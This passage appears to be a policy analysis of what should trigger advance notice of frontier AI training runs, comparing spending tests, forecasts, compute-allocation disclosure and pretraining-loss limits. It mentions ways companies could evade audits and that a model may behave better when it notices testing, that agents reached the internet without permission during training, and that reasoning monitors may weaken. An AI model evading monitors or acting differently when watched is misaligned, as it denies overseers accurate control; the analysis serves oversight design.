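| The company's spending | Yes, from past accounts | Yes, for companies above the cutoff | Yes, through a financial audit |
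| The developer's forecast of capability | Yes, with large errors | Yes, if the forecast allows for them | Only later, against test results |
| How the company divides its compute | No, but soon after the start | Shows the effort, not the result | With an auditor inside the company |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast | In pretraining only | With access to the model and suitable test text |
| Capability tests | No | Yes | Yes, with access to the model |

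### Rules that attach to the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that frontier AI rules should apply to the large companies that build the most powerful models, rather than to individual models. Many of the risks come from how a company behaves between releases, such as how well it protects its weights and what it lets its staff do with unreleased models. A company-based rule covers this conduct whatever the size of the next training run.

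Such a rule also works better when algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a frontier model. If Anthropic trains one with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a test of the company's research spending still covers it, because the company has spent heavily on experiments, staff and other models. Transformer's objection to spending tests is about the money spent on one model, so it has little relevance to a test of the whole company's research spending.

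The main weakness of a spending test is that a company just under the cutoff can still afford a large training run. A company with no large AI revenue that spends $900 million a year on AI research would be exempt under Anthropic's proposal, but on Clark's assumptions a tenth of that budget would pay for a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Accounts also cover only past spending, and a new company that raises $5 billion in March and starts training in June may have spent almost nothing the year before. A spending test should therefore count money already committed to chips and data centres.

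An auditor can check spending more easily than almost anything else on the list, although companies have some freedom in what they call research. But accounts do not show when the next run will begin or what it will involve, so a spending test is best used to decide *who* must give notice. The law could then require covered companies to announce runs that are too small to require notice from anyone else, without placing the same duty on every university and start-up that trains at that scale.

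### Asking developers for a forecast

An authority could also ask the developer directly what it expects its model to be able to do. The early drafts of SB 1047 relied on such judgements, but forecasts have improved somewhat since then, at least for general capability. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, a developer that trains a year after its last model, with five times the compute and a year's typical algorithmic progress, could expect a gain of:

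0.168 × ln 5 + 0.297 ≈ 0.57

This is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A developer using its own recent experiments should be able to do better than this industry-wide average.

Dangerous abilities are harder to forecast. Companies' safety frameworks name the abilities that would worry them most, according to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with only basic training make biological weapons. A company can test for this by asking novices to carry out a simulated version of the task, some with the model's help and some without. No comparable test exists for a model that has only been planned, and the forecast in the equation does not predict how the novices would do.

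A developer also has a reason to forecast low if a high forecast brings extra duties. The incentive is weaker if the forecast goes into a notice that the developer must send anyway. Officials could compare the forecast with the test results a few months later. One wrong forecast would prove nothing, but a company whose models kept exceeding its forecasts would deserve closer attention before its next run.

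### Publishing how a company divides its compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish the share of their chips devoted to each kind of work. The proposal is meant to verify a promise to slow down, but the same records could support a notice rule. The company would log the chip-hours of every job, with details such as who started it and which code and data it used. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into serving customers, checking for misuse, research that improves capabilities, other research, and idle time. The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

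In an invented example, a company that is not trying to slow down gives about two-thirds of its compute to capabilities research. After slowing down, it gives 20% to that research and 51% to customers. A published share for capabilities research includes the thousands of small experiments, missed by a training-compute threshold, that make later models more efficient.

The published share of compute spent on capabilities research is less useful for spotting a particular training run. Experiments and large training runs both count as capabilities research, so a company could stop most of its experiments and start a run of 10^27 FLOP without changing the share. The auditor would see the difference in the underlying logs, but only after the run had begun.

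Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand a determined attempt to cheat. A company could rent chips and leave them out of the log, or label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen believe stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could hide 60,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, those chips would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days. The method is therefore better at verifying a broad change in a company's priorities than at ruling out a secret run.

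Dean and Larsen suggest first including the disclosure in a company's SB 53 framework, and later moving it to financial filings or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect this to prompt careful internal checks, because chief executives and boards will want to be sure that what they sign is true.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss as a common measure for safety standards. He usually writes of perplexity, which is the same information in another form:

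perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's strongest model in November, which the company has not released, had a loss of 0.732. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, so on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

机器之心 summarises four reasons why Pachocki prefers this measure. It reduces a broad range of abilities to one number, and it does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. It may also warn of new abilities that nobody has thought to test, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, when a model may first become dangerous.

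Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them. He also wants them to commit to a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The industry would then set the next limit.

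That window could be close. If loss continued to fall at the 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI since February, a loss of 0.732 in November would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. This estimate is tentative because their trend uses release dates and OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's sharp bend is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

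### Forecasting loss from smaller runs

Loss is attractive for a notice rule because a developer can forecast it with the scaling formula and a few small runs. Better pretraining methods also affect the results of the small runs, so the forecast accounts for them without any change to the law.

Suppose the loss of a developer's models has a floor of 0.50, and every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above that floor. The developer then finds a method that makes training three times as efficient at every scale. The authority wants notice of any model expected to have a loss below 0.70.

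| Training compute | Loss with the old method | Loss with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (small run) | 0.900 | 0.860 |
| 10^24 FLOP (small run) | 0.820 | 0.788 |
| 10^25 FLOP (forecast) | 0.756 | 0.730 |
| 10^26 FLOP (forecast) | 0.705 | 0.684 |
| Compute at which loss reaches 0.70 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

A model trained with the old method also crosses the American compute thresholds if it crosses the loss level. The new method lets the developer reach the same loss with less than half of 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold would miss a model trained this way, but a trigger based on expected loss would still require a notice.

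The forecast is only as accurate as the fitted curve. Two small runs cannot determine the floor. If the floor were 0.40 or 0.55 instead, the old method would reach 0.70 at 8.5 × 10^25 or 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. More small runs would narrow this range. An outsider would need to see those runs, or at least their logs, to check the forecast before training, and could check the actual loss afterwards.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies because it is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,080. If one company divides the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000, they would report losses of 0.72 and 0.54. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters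 instead would remove this particular difference.

Both companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, whereas each now uses its own code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset. Until one exists, an authority could use each company's own curve and ask for notice whenever a planned model is expected to match or beat the company's lowest loss so far. Mowshowitz similarly says that the path within one family of models matters most at first.

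### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes him as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A loss limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still more capable systems within the limit.

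Kaplan also expects developers to distort the measure. A company could change how the size of its training steps shrinks towards the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or switch to a method that does not aim at next-token prediction. The measured loss would look worse, but the model could be just as capable after reinforcement learning. Customers don't buy models for their loss, so the worse figure would do the company almost no harm.

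Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that could never produce the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick at once. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, they might not be able to tell whether an unusual training method was a way around the limit or simply a better method.

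The shared dataset would have to stay secret. A developer under a loss limit wants a bad score, and if it knew the dataset, it could remove similar text from its training data. With most tests, the worry is instead that developers will train on the test data to improve their scores.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting pretraining could make models less safe. He argues that developers would put smaller pretrained models through more intense reinforcement learning, so any badly designed reward would do more harm. 机器之心 reports that he supports this by comparing four recent Claude models that went through the same post-training. An automated audit scored the models for misaligned behaviour, and lower scores are better.

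| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The pattern is consistent, but it rests on only four models, all from one company, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it noticed. Kaplan acknowledges another risk: models with lower loss can do more without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. OpenAI found this in its own models, and the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra has become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan responds that the models used as monitors will improve too, but this is more a hope than a finding.

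Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep improving their methods under a limit without using them in large runs. If a company broke the agreement, or the limit ended, capabilities could jump, so they would also restrict work on better pretraining algorithms. On balance they still support a loss limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki has not named one.

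Several of these objections are much weaker if loss triggers a notice instead of a halt. A company that only has to send a form has little reason to spoil its own measurements, switch to heavier reinforcement learning or save up unused methods. But no adjustment to the loss figure can account for reinforcement learning, so a notice would have to report planned reinforcement learning separately.

### Combining early and late measures

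Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the trained model: a broad capability score, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans still are. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees', who could take these measurements on models the public never sees. Kaplan also supports waiting periods like Anthropic's 14 days.

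He suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index for the broad score. It is harder to distort than loss, because a company that wants a low score must either sell a worse product or lie. The index could also reveal a change in the pace of progress. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, which is quick for a statistical test but much longer than a two-week training run.

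The index is less dependable for the models that a compute threshold misses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the institute prioritizes testing frontier models, so it has fewer results for smaller ones. The scores also depend on how the tester sets up the model. Anthropic's charts compare Claude in its best internal configuration with OpenAI's models in their public configurations. A legal trigger would need the same procedure for both.

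In 2024 Transformer, like Heim and Koessler, wanted compute only to select models for testing. It called clauses that also cover models of similar capability, as in SB 1047's early drafts, "a bit of a fudge" but thought them sometimes necessary. The evidence since then favours keeping selection and testing as separate stages but widening the selection, so that efficient models get through less often:

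| Stage | What would trigger action | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Any developer plans a run above the compute threshold, or a company above the spending cutoff expects a loss below an agreed level | Notice with planned compute, expected loss, planned reinforcement learning and dates |
| End of pretraining | Loss is well below the forecast | The authority asks for an explanation and brings the tests forward |
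| During reinforcement learning | The model starts using tools, or its scores rise faster than expected | Evaluators test for dangerous abilities and for evasion of monitoring |
| Before wide internal use | The test results reach a danger level set in advance | Stronger safeguards, a waiting period or restrictions |

Only the first stage happens early enough for officials to influence how the developer protects the weights or sets up its test environments. The later stages also depend on it, because evaluators have to know when a model will be ready and may need weeks to prepare suitable tests. In the Hugging Face case, agents were already reaching the internet without permission during training, so evaluators who waited for a finished model would have been too late.

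An early notice also puts the developer's expectations on record before anybody knows the result. If a company forecasts a loss of 0.72 and the model reaches 0.69, officials can see that something in its methods has changed, even if the compute was as planned. Without the forecast, the company could describe the same result as routine.

Embedded evaluators will be present only at companies that let them in, which so far only Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to do. A developer attempting its first very large run may have no evaluators, published loss curve or record of past forecasts, but it will know how many chips it has reserved.
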